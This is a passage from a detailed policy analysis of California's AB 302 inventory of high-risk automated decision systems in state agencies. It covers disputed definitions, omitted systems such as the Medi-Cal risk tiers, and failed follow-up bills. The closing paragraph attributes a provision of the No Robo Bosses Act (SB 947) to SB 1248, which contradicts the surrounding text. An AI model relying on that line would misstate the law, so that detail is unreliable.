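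To distinguish these cases, one would need to know whether any output relates to an identifiable client. The technology department wrote that it agreed with all the withdrawals. It may have considered this question, but it published no answer. Four of the six agencies mentioned consulting the technology department before they changed their answers. The Department of Rehabilitation and the Department of Health Care Access and Information did not mention doing so, and their withdrawals most needed an outside check.

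### Whether "including" limits the list

The technology department noted that the six areas listed after "including" in AB 302 "do not include other areas possibly impacted" by high-risk systems, and gave tax-related systems as an example. The remark could mean either that tax systems don't have to be reported or only that the survey form has no suitable heading for them.

There are reasonable arguments for treating the six areas as a complete list. In the same section of the law, the Legislature wrote that safeguards may "include, but are not limited to" certain measures. It left "but are not limited to" out of the definition of high-risk systems, and lawyers often assume that a difference in wording is deliberate. A closed list would also be easier for agencies to apply, because deciding whether an effect is "similarly significant" requires judgment.

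The arguments for reading the list as examples are stronger. "Including" normally introduces examples. If the list were complete, the general phrase about legal or similarly significant effects would add little, because the drafters could have just named the six areas. The California Legislature also used a plain "including" before "a score, classification, or recommendation" in the definition of an automated decision system. Reading the word as a limit there would let an agency escape the law by calling its output a "priority level".

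The bill's history also supports the broader reading. Ward had named fraud detection in tax filings alongside unemployment, and it would be odd for the law to cover one but not the other.

The technology department has also acted on the broader reading. One of its validation questions introduces the six areas with "such as, but not limited to". It accepted the fraud tool and the cannabis analyzer under headings of their own, and plans to reuse the analyzer's heading for later systems with similar effects. Neither agency put its system under "employment", though one could argue that both belong there because benefits replace wages and a license lets an owner earn a living. Since the department accepted these new categories, it would struggle to justify a general exception for taxes.

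This doesn't make every tax system high-risk. The State of California's *Generative AI projects* describes a test in which AI helps call-center staff answer questions about taxes and fees. A wrong answer could be costly, but the tool isn't described as deciding what anyone owes. Software that chose whom to audit would be much closer to the employment department's fraud tool, because it would single out people for an investigation that could end in a bill. A tax agency official who saw the department's remark might wrongly conclude that neither system needs reporting.

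### When a written answer is a simplified output

AB 302's examples of simplified output suit older software that produces a number or a label, whereas generative AI often produces paragraphs. The cannabis analyzer still clearly produces simplified output, because its report comes with a conclusion such as "potentially noncompliant". That conclusion is a classification even though an explanation surrounds it.

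Traffic Mobility Insights is harder to classify because its output depends on the question. It gives an engineer background information when asked for the history of a road, but may give a recommendation when asked which five interchanges need work first. Agencies can fairly object that a tool shouldn't become an automated decision system whenever someone phrases a question a certain way. Otherwise, almost any chatbot in a state office could qualify, and the inventory would consist largely of writing assistants.

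The length of a system's output is a poor reason to exclude it from the definition. If a benefits office replaces a risk score with a chatbot that writes three paragraphs about each applicant and ends by advising approval or denial, the software is more complicated but plays the same role in the decision. Judging a tool by how the agency usually uses it would avoid most cases of covering too much or too little. The definition would then include tools that routinely give advice about applicants and leave out those that only answer occasional background questions.

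### How much help counts as "assist"

The technology department's question about immediate decisions and wider reviews combines two separate issues, how simple the output is and how soon staff act on it. There are four possible combinations, and the question mentions only two of them:

| | Staff act on it at once | Staff use it in a fuller review |
|---|---|---|
| Simple output | A static score of 5, which excludes someone from reentry programs | COMPAS, the fraud tool and the staff version of the cannabis analyzer |
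| More complex output | A chatbot's long assessment that a clerk simply adopts | Caltrans' traffic tool |

The question is about the top left and bottom right, but much of the inventory belongs in the top right, where a simple score is used alongside other evidence.

The department had some reason to ask about the wider process. Officials consult maps, search engines and spreadsheets before making decisions, and all of these loosely "assist" them. An inventory of thousands of such tools would make the few that matter hard to find. If a committee has ten documents and one contains a score that nobody looks at, it's fair to doubt that the score materially affects anyone, and the only way to find out is to ask how staff use it.

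Still, the Legislature wrote "assist or replace" and set no minimum amount of help. A later review doesn't undo an earlier effect. For example, a fraud alert can delay someone's benefits while staff wait for documents, even if they eventually approve the claim. The score may also influence the review, as at Twente, where staff used Proctorio's highlights to decide which parts of a video to watch. If a fuller review were enough to exclude a system, an agency could remove one from the list by adding a meeting to its procedure.

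California's hiring regulations are similarly broad. According to DLA Piper's *California AI employment regulations take effect* (2025), they cover a computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates" human decision-making. They would therefore apply to a screening tool even if a recruiter made the final choice.

A reasonable test is whether staff would usually treat the person differently at the next step if the system's output were different. A map or a score that staff ignore would fail this test. The fraud tool would pass because an alert leads to a request for documents, and COMPAS would pass wherever a committee uses its results to assign places in a program.

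Caltrans withdrew the traffic tool partly because it doesn't "substantially assist" human decisions. AB 302 doesn't contain the word "substantially", so this is a stricter standard than the law's. The agency wrote only "assist" for the safety tool, so the extra word may have been a slip. The technology department agreed with the outcome and published the statement without correcting it. The word made no difference for a tool that answers questions about traffic, but the corrections department could use it to withdraw COMPAS by arguing that its committees also consider other factors.

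## Systems critics say are still missing

In their CalMatters commentary, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson also name two systems that no agency reported in either survey. One is the assessment for In-Home Supportive Services, which provides help at home for people who are older, blind or disabled. The other is a model that assigns risk tiers to people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes. Johnson noted that the second report also left out several generative AI tools. An omission doesn't necessarily violate AB 302, though, and the argument for listing the Medi-Cal model is much stronger than the one for listing a chatbot.

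### The assessment for In-Home Supportive Services

A county social worker visits the applicant at home and judges how much help the person needs in eleven areas, such as bathing, eating and preparing meals. The worker ranks each area from 1 to 5. A 1 means the person can manage alone, a 3 that they need minimal help, a 4 that they need substantial help, and a 5 that they can't do any part of the task. The state's case management software then combines the ranks into a single functional index score.

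The California Department of Social Services' *All-County Letter No. 09-56* (2009) explains the calculation. If $r_i$ is the rank in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that area, then

$$\text{score} = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{11} w_i\,(r_i - 1)$$

The weights add up to 1, so the score also runs from 1 to 5. The department based the weights on the average hours for each task across the counties. Preparing and cleaning up after meals has a weight of 0.222, while housework, laundry and shopping have a combined weight of 0.115.

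Suppose a woman can't do any housework, laundry or shopping, needs minimal help with meals and manages everything else alone. Her score is $1 + 4(0.115) + 2(0.222) \approx 1.90$. If the social worker had called her need for help with meals "substantial" instead of "minimal", her score would have been 2.13.

Under a 2009 law, that one judgment would have decided whether she got any services. The law set a minimum score of 2.00, with exceptions for people who needed protective supervision or paramedical care. In a 2009 letter, the department told counties that its software would automatically end services on 1 November for existing recipients who scored below the minimum. Recipients would first learn their ranks and scores from the notices of the change. They could then ask a judge to review a rank, but not the cutoff. A federal court blocked the cuts in October, before they took effect, so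 the letter shows how the state planned to use the score, not how counties decide today. Copeland and Glaberson write that the assessment system has led to service cuts, but they give no dates or numbers.

Today, the individual ranks seem to matter more than the total. Social workers use them to help work out a person's hours for most services, according to a worksheet for recipients from the advocacy group Disability Rights California. For many tasks, state guidelines suggest a range of hours for each rank. According to Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 12301.2*, counties must use these guidelines, which must also help workers recognize when someone's needs fall outside the range. A worker can make an exception only if the person needs it to remain safely at home, according to LSNC, a legal aid organization. The Orange County Social Services Agency's *Needs Assessment Policy*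 (2024) still includes both the index and the guidelines, and requires an assessment at every intake and reassessment.

The number of hours of help a disabled person gets is clearly important enough for AB 302, but it is less clear whether a computer assists in the decision. A social worker chooses the ranks, and a table of hours for each rank does not require a computer. If the software only adds up the ranks and nobody uses the total, it is much like a calculator, which AB 302 excludes.

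On the other hand, the weights come from statistics on past hours, and the output is a score. When the state introduced the system in 1988, the California Department of Social Services told counties they could use the score to compare clients and evaluate proposed need. *California's IHSS Assessment and Authorization Practices* (Barnes, 1994) described the index as a tool for determining hours. Both documents are decades old, so whether the system belongs on the list depends on what counties do with the score now. It would clearly have belonged there under the 2009 cutoff.

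The omission may also be because counties are exempt from AB 302. But the law covers systems that a state agency develops, even if someone else uses them, and the state wrote the assessment rules and provides the software. The Department of Social Services answered both surveys without naming a system. Neither report includes Social Services' reasons, because the technology department published explanations only from agencies that had first said "yes".

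### The Medi-Cal risk tiers

The Medi-Cal model fits the legal definition much better. It places each eligible member in a low, medium-rising or high-risk tier once a month. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes thirteen machine learning models: five for adults, five for children and three for pregnancy and the postpartum period. The adult and child models were trained on the claims and eligibility records of more than 15 million people.

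Each model estimates a person's chance of the outcomes listed in the California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document Summary* (2025). For adults and children, the estimates cover the next year. Some outcomes are harmful events, such as a psychiatric admission, a drug overdose or unstable housing. Others are missed care, such as going without dental visits or antidepressants that a person probably needs. Including missed care is sensible because a model designed only to identify expensive patients can wrongly classify someone who never sees a doctor as healthy.

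The software turns the estimates into tiers, and an adult or child who is high-risk in any one area is high-risk overall. The pregnancy results stay separate for now. The tiers exclude people who also have Medicare because the state's data on them is incomplete. The department set the cutoffs so that no more than about 10 percent of members statewide would be high-risk, roughly the share it thought health plans could handle. It chose cutoffs that catch a similar share of cases in each area rather than the most cases overall.

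Unlike the agencies on California's list, the department published error figures. The area under the curve for the adult and child models ranges from 0.75 to 0.94. The high-risk tier includes 23 percent of the adults who go on to have one of the predicted outcomes, and the department flags 1.75 adults for each one it correctly identifies. About 43 percent of alerts for adults are therefore false ($1 - 1/1.75$), as are about 49 percent of alerts for children.

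If 10 percent of adults are in the high-risk tier, these figures imply the following for every 1,000 adults:

| | Has a predicted outcome | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk tier | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Lower tiers | 191 | 709 | 900 |
| Total | 248 | 752 | 1,000 |

The model misses more than three-quarters of the adults with a predicted outcome, largely because of the 10 percent limit. Even a perfect model could flag only 100 of the 248. Adults in the high-risk tier are a little more than twice as likely as average to have one of the outcomes.

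The tiers will soon affect who gets help. According to *About RSST*, a page on the California Department of Health Care Services' website, health plans must use them from 1 January 2027 to prioritize outreach, decide how often to assess members, plan their care and connect them to services. Plans had until 25 September 2026 to explain how they would do this, and the department says it will monitor their progress in reaching high-risk members.

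A false alert may lead to little more than an unnecessary phone call to a healthy person. A missed case is worse, because someone who needs help may have to wait behind people in a higher tier. The department's fairness test addresses this second error by comparing the share of true cases that the model catches in different groups, including groups by race, language and sex. It aims for at least 80 percent of the statewide average in each. One subgroup of adults and one of children fell short, which the department attributes to how it defined the outcomes. For example, some measures of missed care apply only to girls, which made the results for boys slightly worse. But the test relies on claims data, so the model could still pass for a group whose illnesses doctors often fail to diagnose.

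AB 302 covers systems that only assist a decision, and it specifically mentions decisions that "materially impact access to" health care. This weakens the best argument for leaving the model off the list, which is that a tier doesn't approve or deny anything. The department also says the tiers support health plans' own tools and don't replace them, but it limited the high-risk tier because plans can't reach everyone. The tiers would set priorities much as the corrections department's static risk score does, and that department listed its score partly because it affects who gets priority for classes.

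The department's failure to name the model in the second survey is hard to justify, because AB 302 includes systems in development and plans had been required to prepare for this one since July 2025. The department might have thought it was too early to report the model, since plans did not have to use the tiers in 2025. As late as August 2026, it wrote that decisions about formal adoption were "still forthcoming". The technology department's next report is due on 1 January 2027, the day plans must start using the tiers.

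Although the inventory omits the model, the Department of Health Care Services has published a technical document on it of about 140 pages, far more than AB 302 requires, and calls the method open-source. But a legislator who relied on the inventory would not know that the model existed.

### Poppy and other generative AI tools

The California Department of Technology, which also compiles the inventory, built Poppy, a generative AI assistant for state employees, and began a pilot in September 2025. Poppy has been available to departments across the state since 1 July 2026. More than 2,700 employees in more than 70 departments used it during the pilot, according to the department's press release *Poppy* (2026). GovTech's *CDT's AI Assistant, Poppy, Goes Mainstream* reports that the assistant offers ten models and that the department asked the Legislature for $1 million to expand it this year.

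Departments don't have to use Poppy. Those that do can pay $8 per user per month or a flat monthly rate of $7,500 to $50,000, according to the California Department of Technology's *Tech Alert* (2026). Departments can also buy similar products at a discount. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) reported a deal in June that gives state and local agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. In December, OpenAI agreed to let them use ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage, according to *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026).

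An employee who uses Poppy to summarize a bill or draft onboarding materials isn't using an automated decision system, because the output isn't a score or recommendation about anyone and no discretionary decision about a person depends on it.

The same assistant can become a high-risk system if someone uses it differently. The California Department of Technology's product page *Powering business transformation in state government* says that employees can build custom AI tools in Poppy and connect Poppy to existing databases. Suppose a benefits worker builds a tool that reads applications and labels each one "likely eligible" or "needs review", and the office processes the first group first. The language model is the same, but its output is now a classification that affects how soon people get benefits. The cannabis analyzer and the tool in Cal State's discontinued hiring trial are real examples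 of this kind of use.

The technology department advertises one use of Poppy that may come close to this. It suggests that procurement, finance and front-line teams use Poppy to "validate documentation against policy". Checking a large company's invoice this way would be harmless, but checking a claimant's medical letter could influence whether that person gets benefits. The department doesn't specify which documents it means.

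*Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech* (Governor of California, 2025) states that Poppy does not use Californians' personally identifiable information. If employees follow that rule, Poppy will be harder to use for decisions about individuals. But the technology department describes safeguards that detect such information, and detection can fail. An employee could also remove the name from a case, ask Poppy whether the applicant qualifies, and act on the answer.

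Of the two pilots Johnson mentions, the call-center tool for business tax questions probably falls outside the definition. The other supports state employees who work on homelessness. A tool that ranked people for housing would be covered because AB 302 names housing, but one that summarized research on shelters would not. Johnson's short description doesn't show which of these the pilot more closely resembles.

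Cal State would have good reason to report a use of ChatGPT if an instructor had it suggest grades or an office had it rank scholarship applicants. Providing access to the chatbot isn't enough to put the university's contract on the list, because when a student uses ChatGPT to study, the university isn't using it to make a decision about that student.

These tools are therefore weaker evidence of a gap in the 2025 inventory than the Medi-Cal model. But they will make later inventories harder to compile, because the officials who answer the yearly survey may never hear about a custom tool that one analyst built for a small team. The technology department can more easily find such tools in Poppy, which it runs, than in products agencies buy elsewhere. For example, before employees share a tool with colleagues, the department could ask them whether it will help decide anything about a person.

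### Bodies that don't have to report

AB 302 exempts the University of California, the courts and the Legislature, but not California State University. A University of California campus could use Turnitin's AI detector the same way Cal State does without having to report it. CalMatters has reported that California judges are testing an AI clerk and that people won't know whether it is being used in their cases.

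The exemption for local government may matter more, because cities and counties make many of the decisions that AB 302 was meant to cover. County workers, for example, assess people for In-Home Supportive Services. Local agencies qualify for the Claude and ChatGPT discounts but have no duty to report under AB 302. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* suggests that the company's tools could mean "faster processing of government applications". If a county had ChatGPT recommend which applications to approve, AB 302 would not require the county to disclose it.

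Some controversial uses of AI by exempt bodies would not belong on the list even if those bodies had to report. CalMatters mentioned the state's bar association, which used AI to write questions for its licensing exam. Badly written questions could keep someone from becoming a lawyer, but software that writes questions doesn't score or classify the people who answer them.

The same article said that Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, was using generative AI but did not have to report to the California Department of Technology. The department has treated it as though it had to report. The department recorded a response from Covered California in its first report. In the second, it included Covered California among the agencies "required by statute to respond" and did not list it among the seven exceptions. So Covered California took part in both surveys, and it named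 no high-risk system in either.

Whether Covered California has to report is less certain. AB 302 exempts "any board" apart from the parole board and the licensing boards under the Department of Consumer Affairs, and Covered California is an independent public entity with its own governing board. The technology department's list also includes the State Board of Equalization and the Board of State and Community Corrections, which the law appears to exempt, so the list doesn't show who is legally required to report. CalMatters may therefore be right that Covered California has no legal duty to do so. The article doesn't explain what Covered California uses generative AI for, so it is also unclear whether it had anything to report.

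### An unreleased inventory and a large cost estimate

In late 2023, Governor Newsom ordered the technology department to compile a separate inventory of high-risk uses of generative AI in the executive branch. CalMatters requested a copy, but the department refused. Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer, called releasing it an unnecessary security risk.

The second report lists the products and the categories of data for eight systems, two of which use generative AI. The department could presumably publish the same information from the governor's inventory and withhold technical details that might help an attacker, such as how a model connects to a sensitive database. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether agencies classed the tax and homelessness pilots as high-risk, or whether the inventory has any entries.

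Cost estimates from the Legislature also suggest that the state has more systems than it has disclosed. In 2024, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed requiring state agencies to assess the risks of algorithms that can make a "consequential decision" about someone's life. In three analyses, legislative staff estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. A person familiar with the analyses told CalMatters that these estimates and the first report's count of zero could not both be true.

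Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said he couldn't fully explain the difference, but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. Agencies may also exaggerate the cost of a requirement they don't want, and reporting no systems in the inventory saves them work, so the estimates are a poor guide to the number of missing systems. Still, even $100 million a year would be $12.5 million for each of the eight systems now on the list, so the analysts must have expected either far more systems or extremely expensive assessments.

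## Other public inventories and proposals for stronger rules

California's first report was an extreme case because it listed no systems, but other governments have also published incomplete inventories. Federal agencies started earlier, in 2021, after a 2020 executive order from the first Trump administration asked them to list their uses of AI. The Federation of American Scientists describes the resulting inventory as "relatively transparent" and notes that the Biden administration continued it and the second Trump administration updated it. But Siegel Singh acknowledged that many agencies initially left out some of their uses despite having guidance.

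That makes an innocent explanation of California's report of zero high-risk systems slightly more plausible. It also suggests that an inventory needs several editions before anyone should trust it, and California has only two more due.

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act requires the police department to disclose its surveillance technology, and an inspector general has examined how the department complies. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson write in a CalMatters commentary that the inspector general and outside groups caught the department using loopholes to avoid scrutiny of some technologies, such as robot dogs. The department also described its policies and capabilities too vaguely for meaningful oversight.

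An inspector general would probably have caught California's omission of its prison scores, since the state's own regulations mention them. New York's experience suggests that vague entries would have been the next problem, and California's second report already has them. For example, the corrections department calls COMPAS "validated" without naming a study.

### The argument that disclosure entrenches the systems

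Copeland and Glaberson think that AB 302 was bound to fail, and that disclosure laws in general can do harm. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and nobody verifies their answers or penalizes wrong ones.
2. Disclosure laws elsewhere have had similar failures.
3. An agency that describes its own technology can present it favorably and so influence what lawmakers pay attention to.
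4. A disclosure law concedes that agencies may use these systems, then builds an expensive bureaucracy around them. This makes the systems a normal part of government and harder to remove.

The two surveys amply support the premise about self-reporting, but the evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Copeland and Glaberson say that transparency bills have failed "nationwide", but they discuss only New York's law and a group of local laws on "community control" of police surveillance. They don't mention the federal inventory, which is a partial success. The failures they describe also come from police departments, which may have stronger reasons for secrecy than a university or a health agency.

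They cite Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, on favorable descriptions. He warns that policymakers "fixate on whatever instantiation of technology" its proponents show them. For example, the technology department's summary in California's second report presents all three corrections systems as ways to assess rehabilitative needs, though one of them recommends sanctions for people on parole. AB 302 requires agencies to describe the alternatives to each system, which could widen the discussion, but the agencies write those descriptions too.

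The claim about entrenchment is the most interesting and has the least evidence. AB 302 can't have caused the state to adopt COMPAS in 2006, the static risk score in 2009 or the fraud tool in 2020, because the law dates from 2023. It could still make such systems harder to remove, if officials treated listing as a kind of approval. Showing this would require evidence that officials defended a system because it was on the list, or that agencies abandoned systems less often after reporting them. Copeland and Glaberson offer neither.

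"Expensive" is also a strange word for AB 302, which the technology department carried out with emails, forms and a few meetings. It better describes stricter laws, which require staff to test systems and hear appeals. Any law short of a ban allows agencies to use automated systems, so objecting to AB 302 on that ground also means objecting to most of the stronger rules proposed in California. Copeland and Glaberson end by urging lawmakers to "get serious" but don't say whether they want testing requirements or bans. Testing would require some version of an inventory, because nobody can test a system without knowing that it exists.

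### What people can do with the list

The best reply to them is that the second report disclosed facts that agencies had withheld. In 2025, the employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used its fraud algorithm. A year later, Johnson cited a state document to report that it did. According to the entry on the static risk score, everyone with a 5 is excluded from the community reentry programs, and the corrections department can't change an automated score. A lawyer for someone in prison can use statements like these without first proving that the score exists.

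But most of the evidence about errors in these systems came from people who could demand records or analyze data. The State Auditor found that prisons were ignoring the COMPAS results, and the Legislative Analyst's Office showed how many legitimate unemployment claims the 2020 freeze had stopped. Neither needed the inventory. *SB 1248 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, mentions a similar case from abroad, a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. Investigators found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. An inventory can help investigators decide where to look, but they still have to investigate to find the errors.

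An inventory can also mislead the people who rely on it. According to the committee's analysis, AB 302 was meant to give the state a view of these systems "before further regulating their use". The analysis cited the first report's count of zero, with evident disbelief, because no other count was available in April 2026. On 14 May, the Senate's fiscal committee stopped SB 1248, a bill to regulate the systems. The technology department released the second report, which listed six systems in use, four weeks later. Had the department met its 1 January deadline, senators would have had that list when they considered the bill. They might have stopped the bill anyway, but the delay made the list much less useful for that decision.

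A public list also does little for people who don't know that a system has scored them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, said of AB 1018, another of the bills, that people can't appeal or contest a decision unless they know an automated system was involved (LAist, *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*, republished from CalMatters). A student could read the entire second report and still not learn whether Turnitin had flagged her essay. She would need an individual notice, which AB 302 doesn't require.

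### Three bills that would have gone further

In the 2025–26 session, legislators proposed three bills that would have regulated automated decisions in addition to listing them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 and Senator Padilla's SB 420 covered both businesses and government, while Senator Cabaldon's SB 1248 covered only state agencies. AB 1018 changed so much between 2025 and 2026 that it's best to treat the two versions separately.

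| | AB 1018, 2025 | AB 1018, August 2026 | SB 420 | SB 1248 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Impact assessments, with outside audits from 2030 | Removed | Impact assessments, mainly for new systems | Accuracy reviews by the agency |
| Notice to the person | Yes | General notice before a decision, individual notice after a bad outcome | Yes | Agency may document the use instead |
| Human review | Appeal and correction | Appeal after a bad outcome | Appeal where technically feasible | Before any adverse action |
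| Enforcement | Fines of up to $25,000 per violation, or lawsuits | Lawsuits by public authorities | Fines, after 45 days to fix the problem | None stated |

None of them became law, although SB 420's final steps are less well documented than the others'. AB 1018 and SB 1248 would have added sections to the state's codes and left AB 302 unchanged. Even if they had passed, the technology department could have kept accepting a "no" without checking it.

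### AB 1018 and its last-minute revival

AB 1018 started as the broadest of the three. Its 2025 version would have given people the right to know when an automated system helped make an important decision about them, and to have an error corrected within 30 days. It would have required developers, among other things, to test their systems for bias. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), the bill's sponsors were the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, and the Assembly passed it 50 to 16.

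More than 70 organizations opposed Bauer-Kahan's bill. Hospitals and Kaiser Permanente argued that it would raise costs and harm patient care, while business groups objected to its general wording. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, warned that courts might have to give up the tools they use to assess risk before trial. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill in the last hours of the 2025 session to allow more time for talks with the governor and opponents.

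The bill came back in a much narrower form on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from an Orange County business group that opposed the bill, explains that the new version dropped the impact assessments and third-party audits. The new version mainly required developers to supply instructions and technical information. Some summaries still mentioned impact assessments, but they seem to describe the older version.

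The text of 28 August, published in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), still had a useful rule for people whose access to a service was denied or restricted. The agency would have had to explain its decision, and the system's role in it, within 30 days. The person could then have asked which personal characteristics the system had assessed, where the information came from, and which factors had an unusually large effect.

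The source of the information could matter most to someone claiming unemployment benefits. If the fraud tool had wrongly matched a claimant to a jail record, the claimant could have found out about the match and disputed it. But the bill excluded "identity verification" tools, and most of the alerts in the December 2020 freeze concerned identity. The employment department could have argued that the bill didn't cover those alerts, though the tool also produces a risk score and checks for other kinds of fraud.

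The bill probably would not have covered the prison and parole systems either. CalMatters had described the 2025 bill as covering criminal justice, but the August 2026 text lists employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, government benefits or services, and insurance. The list included school discipline, so the bill was more likely to cover the university's two tools. It went further than AB 302 in at least one respect, because it applied to local governments.

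The bill was weak on notice *before* a decision, since agencies could have met the requirement with a general statement on a website. It also excluded generative AI that was not intended or advertised for evaluating people. If a benefits worker used a general chatbot to sort applications, a court might have had to decide whether the worker's intention counted or the company's.

Even this version failed. It was ready for a final Senate vote on 30 August, the day before the session ended. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead because it did not pass the Senate by the deadline. Bauer-Kahan had been trying to pass such a law since 2023.

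### SB 420 and systems already in use

SB 420 shared many of AB 1018's aims, but it would have been a poor remedy for the problem that AB 302 exposed because of how it treated older systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 420 (Padilla)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have required organizations to assess a high-risk system within two years of first using it, but only if they started using it after 1 January 2026. Developers would have had to assess an older product only if they substantially modified it.

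The second report covers program year 2025, so all six systems in use were almost certainly old enough to be exempt from the agency's assessment. The people they score would still have gained a right to notice and, where technically feasible, to an appeal, because the description of those rules doesn't include a cutoff date.

State agencies also had an exception for newer systems. An agency could rely on the developer's assessment, which it had to keep confidential, instead of doing its own if it used the product as the developer intended, followed certain safeguards and had no reason to expect discrimination. This would have kept several agencies from repeating the same test on one product. But a vendor's test isn't enough for a product like Proctorio, because each instructor chooses the weights that determine a student's suspicion level.

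Unlike AB 302 and SB 1248, SB 420 barred anyone from using a system that an assessment found likely to discriminate illegally until they had added safeguards and tested it again. The state could impose a $25,000 fine for each violation involving discrimination, but only after giving the violator 45 days to fix it.

### SB 1248 and the human in the loop

Senator Cabaldon's bill concerned state agency services, such as public benefits and professional licenses. Its best-known rule barred agencies from using an automated output as the *sole* basis for denying someone a service, unless state or federal law expressly allowed it. By itself, this rule would have changed little, because agencies already describe their scores as one factor among several.

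Two other rules in the text published in CalMatters' *SB 1248* (2026) were stricter. A person had to review any output suggesting that someone was ineligible, or other adverse action, before the agency acted on it. The agency also had to check outputs for accuracy before relying on them if they could materially affect services. If "adverse action" includes stopping payments, the first rule would have barred the employment department from freezing more than a million unemployment claims before checking them.

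The bill also required each agency to review the accuracy of a system's outputs from the start and periodically after that, using either all of them or a statistically valid sample. A sample doesn't have to be large. If the employment department investigated 400 randomly chosen fraud alerts and found half of them false, the margin of error would be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 0.05$$

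or five percentage points either way. That would be far better than anything the department has published about the tool's present errors. But SB 1248 didn't require agencies to publish their reviews, and it left "acceptable accuracy" undefined. A sample of alerts also can't reveal how much fraud the tool misses.

SB 1248 would have done less for people in prison. A sanction for breaking a parole rule would be hard to call a "service". A place in a rehabilitation class might be one, but the bill exempted "competitive determinations", and the corrections department could have argued that people compete for limited places.

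At a hearing in April, Cabaldon said the bill would keep a "human in the loop" when agencies reject applications for benefits or licenses. ArcaMax reported that he gave two examples of automated systems already in place: automatic admission of qualified high school graduates to California State University, and the system that determines eligibility for Medi-Cal. Neither is on the AB 302 list, so the senator and the technology department could be referring to entirely different systems when they discuss automated decisions in state government. Leaving these two off the list may be correct, because a program that only applies fixed eligibility rules need not use statistics or replace anyone's discretion.

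Three labor organizations opposed SB 1248: SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions, and AFSCME California, which represents public employees. SEIU was a sponsor of AB 1018, but the unions probably opposed SB 1248 because it also encouraged automation. Its opening findings listed slow government services as a problem and freeing staff from "repetitive administrative tasks" as a benefit of automated systems. The bill let agencies use such systems to check whether applications met minimum eligibility thresholds, which a union could reasonably read as permission to replace workers.

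Two policy committees approved SB 1248 with no votes against it. The Senate Appropriations Committee then put it on the "suspense file", where it sets aside bills that would cost the state money, and held it there on 14 May 2026. The bill's history doesn't include a reason, so it is unclear whether its cost or the unions' opposition contributed to the decision.

### Why the cost estimates were so high

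Legislative staff's cost estimates for Bauer-Kahan's 2024 proposal were hard to square with the first report's count of zero, and similar estimates followed for AB 1018. The figures are easier to understand next to those for SB 1248:

| Proposal | Estimated cost | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | Hundreds of millions a year, with ongoing costs in the billions | Not broken down |
| AB 1018, legislative staff in 2025 | Hundreds of millions | State agencies, local agencies and courts |
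| AB 1018, Judicial Council in 2025 | Up to $300 million a year | Presumably the courts |
| SB 1248 in 2026 | About $5.9 million a year, plus unknown agency costs | State agencies |

Differences in who had to comply explain much of the contradiction for AB 1018. AB 1018's costs included courts and local governments, which AB 302 exempts. If the Judicial Council's $300 million was for the courts alone, it could account for "hundreds of millions" even if every state agency had truthfully answered "no". The Judicial Council opposed the bill, though, so its figure may be high.

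The number of systems is also a poor guide to cost, because the cost of notices and appeals depends on how many people are affected. Suppose that six systems led to a million adverse decisions a year, 5 percent of people appealed, and each appeal took three hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The appeals alone would cost $15 million a year. A few systems could therefore lead to high costs, though reaching billions of dollars with six systems would require far more extreme assumptions.

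SB 1248 also used a different definition, covering every automated decision system that an agency used to provide services, whether or not it was high-risk. About 90 percent of its estimated cost came from the Department of General Services, which wanted $5.28 million a year, mostly for 31 positions in an office that certifies small businesses and firms owned by disabled veterans. That department had named no high-risk system in either survey. It may use software that counts as an automated decision system but isn't high-risk, or it may have read the bill very broadly. The Civil Rights Department, by contrast, expected its direct costs to be minor.

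As Porat suggested, future systems may account for some of the rest. Deirdre Mulligan of UC Berkeley agreed in CalMatters (2025) that the estimates might signal plans for more high-risk automation. But AB 302 also requires agencies to report systems they have proposed or are developing, so a plan definite enough to have a budget should usually have been on the list. An agency that only expected to buy a system eventually could have included it in a cost estimate without having to report it.

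The remaining explanation is that the survey answers were wrong, as they were for at least the corrections department. But adding a few plausible omissions, such as the Medi-Cal risk tiers, would not bring the total into the billions, so the cost estimates could still be wrong. Legislative staff did not answer CalMatters' questions about their calculations, so the largest figure remains unexplained.

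In 2025, Bauer-Kahan said the cost estimates for a stricter law she wrote surprised her because CalMatters had reported that state agencies made little use of automated systems. That reporting was about the technology department's survey, so the survey's false count of zero gave her a reason to think the law would be cheap. Copeland and Glaberson saw the same undercount as proof that the state needed a stricter law.

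### What became law in autumn 2026

The governor did sign a rule against fully automated decisions, but it protects people at work. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, amends the state's Labor Code to prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

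SB 1248 also covers cases where the employer relies *primarily* on such a system. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that a person must then corroborate the output. The employer has to notify the employee when announcing the decision and, on request, describe the data behind it. These requirements partly address the weakness in the bill's best-known rule, because an employer can't escape every duty by having a manager sign the decision.

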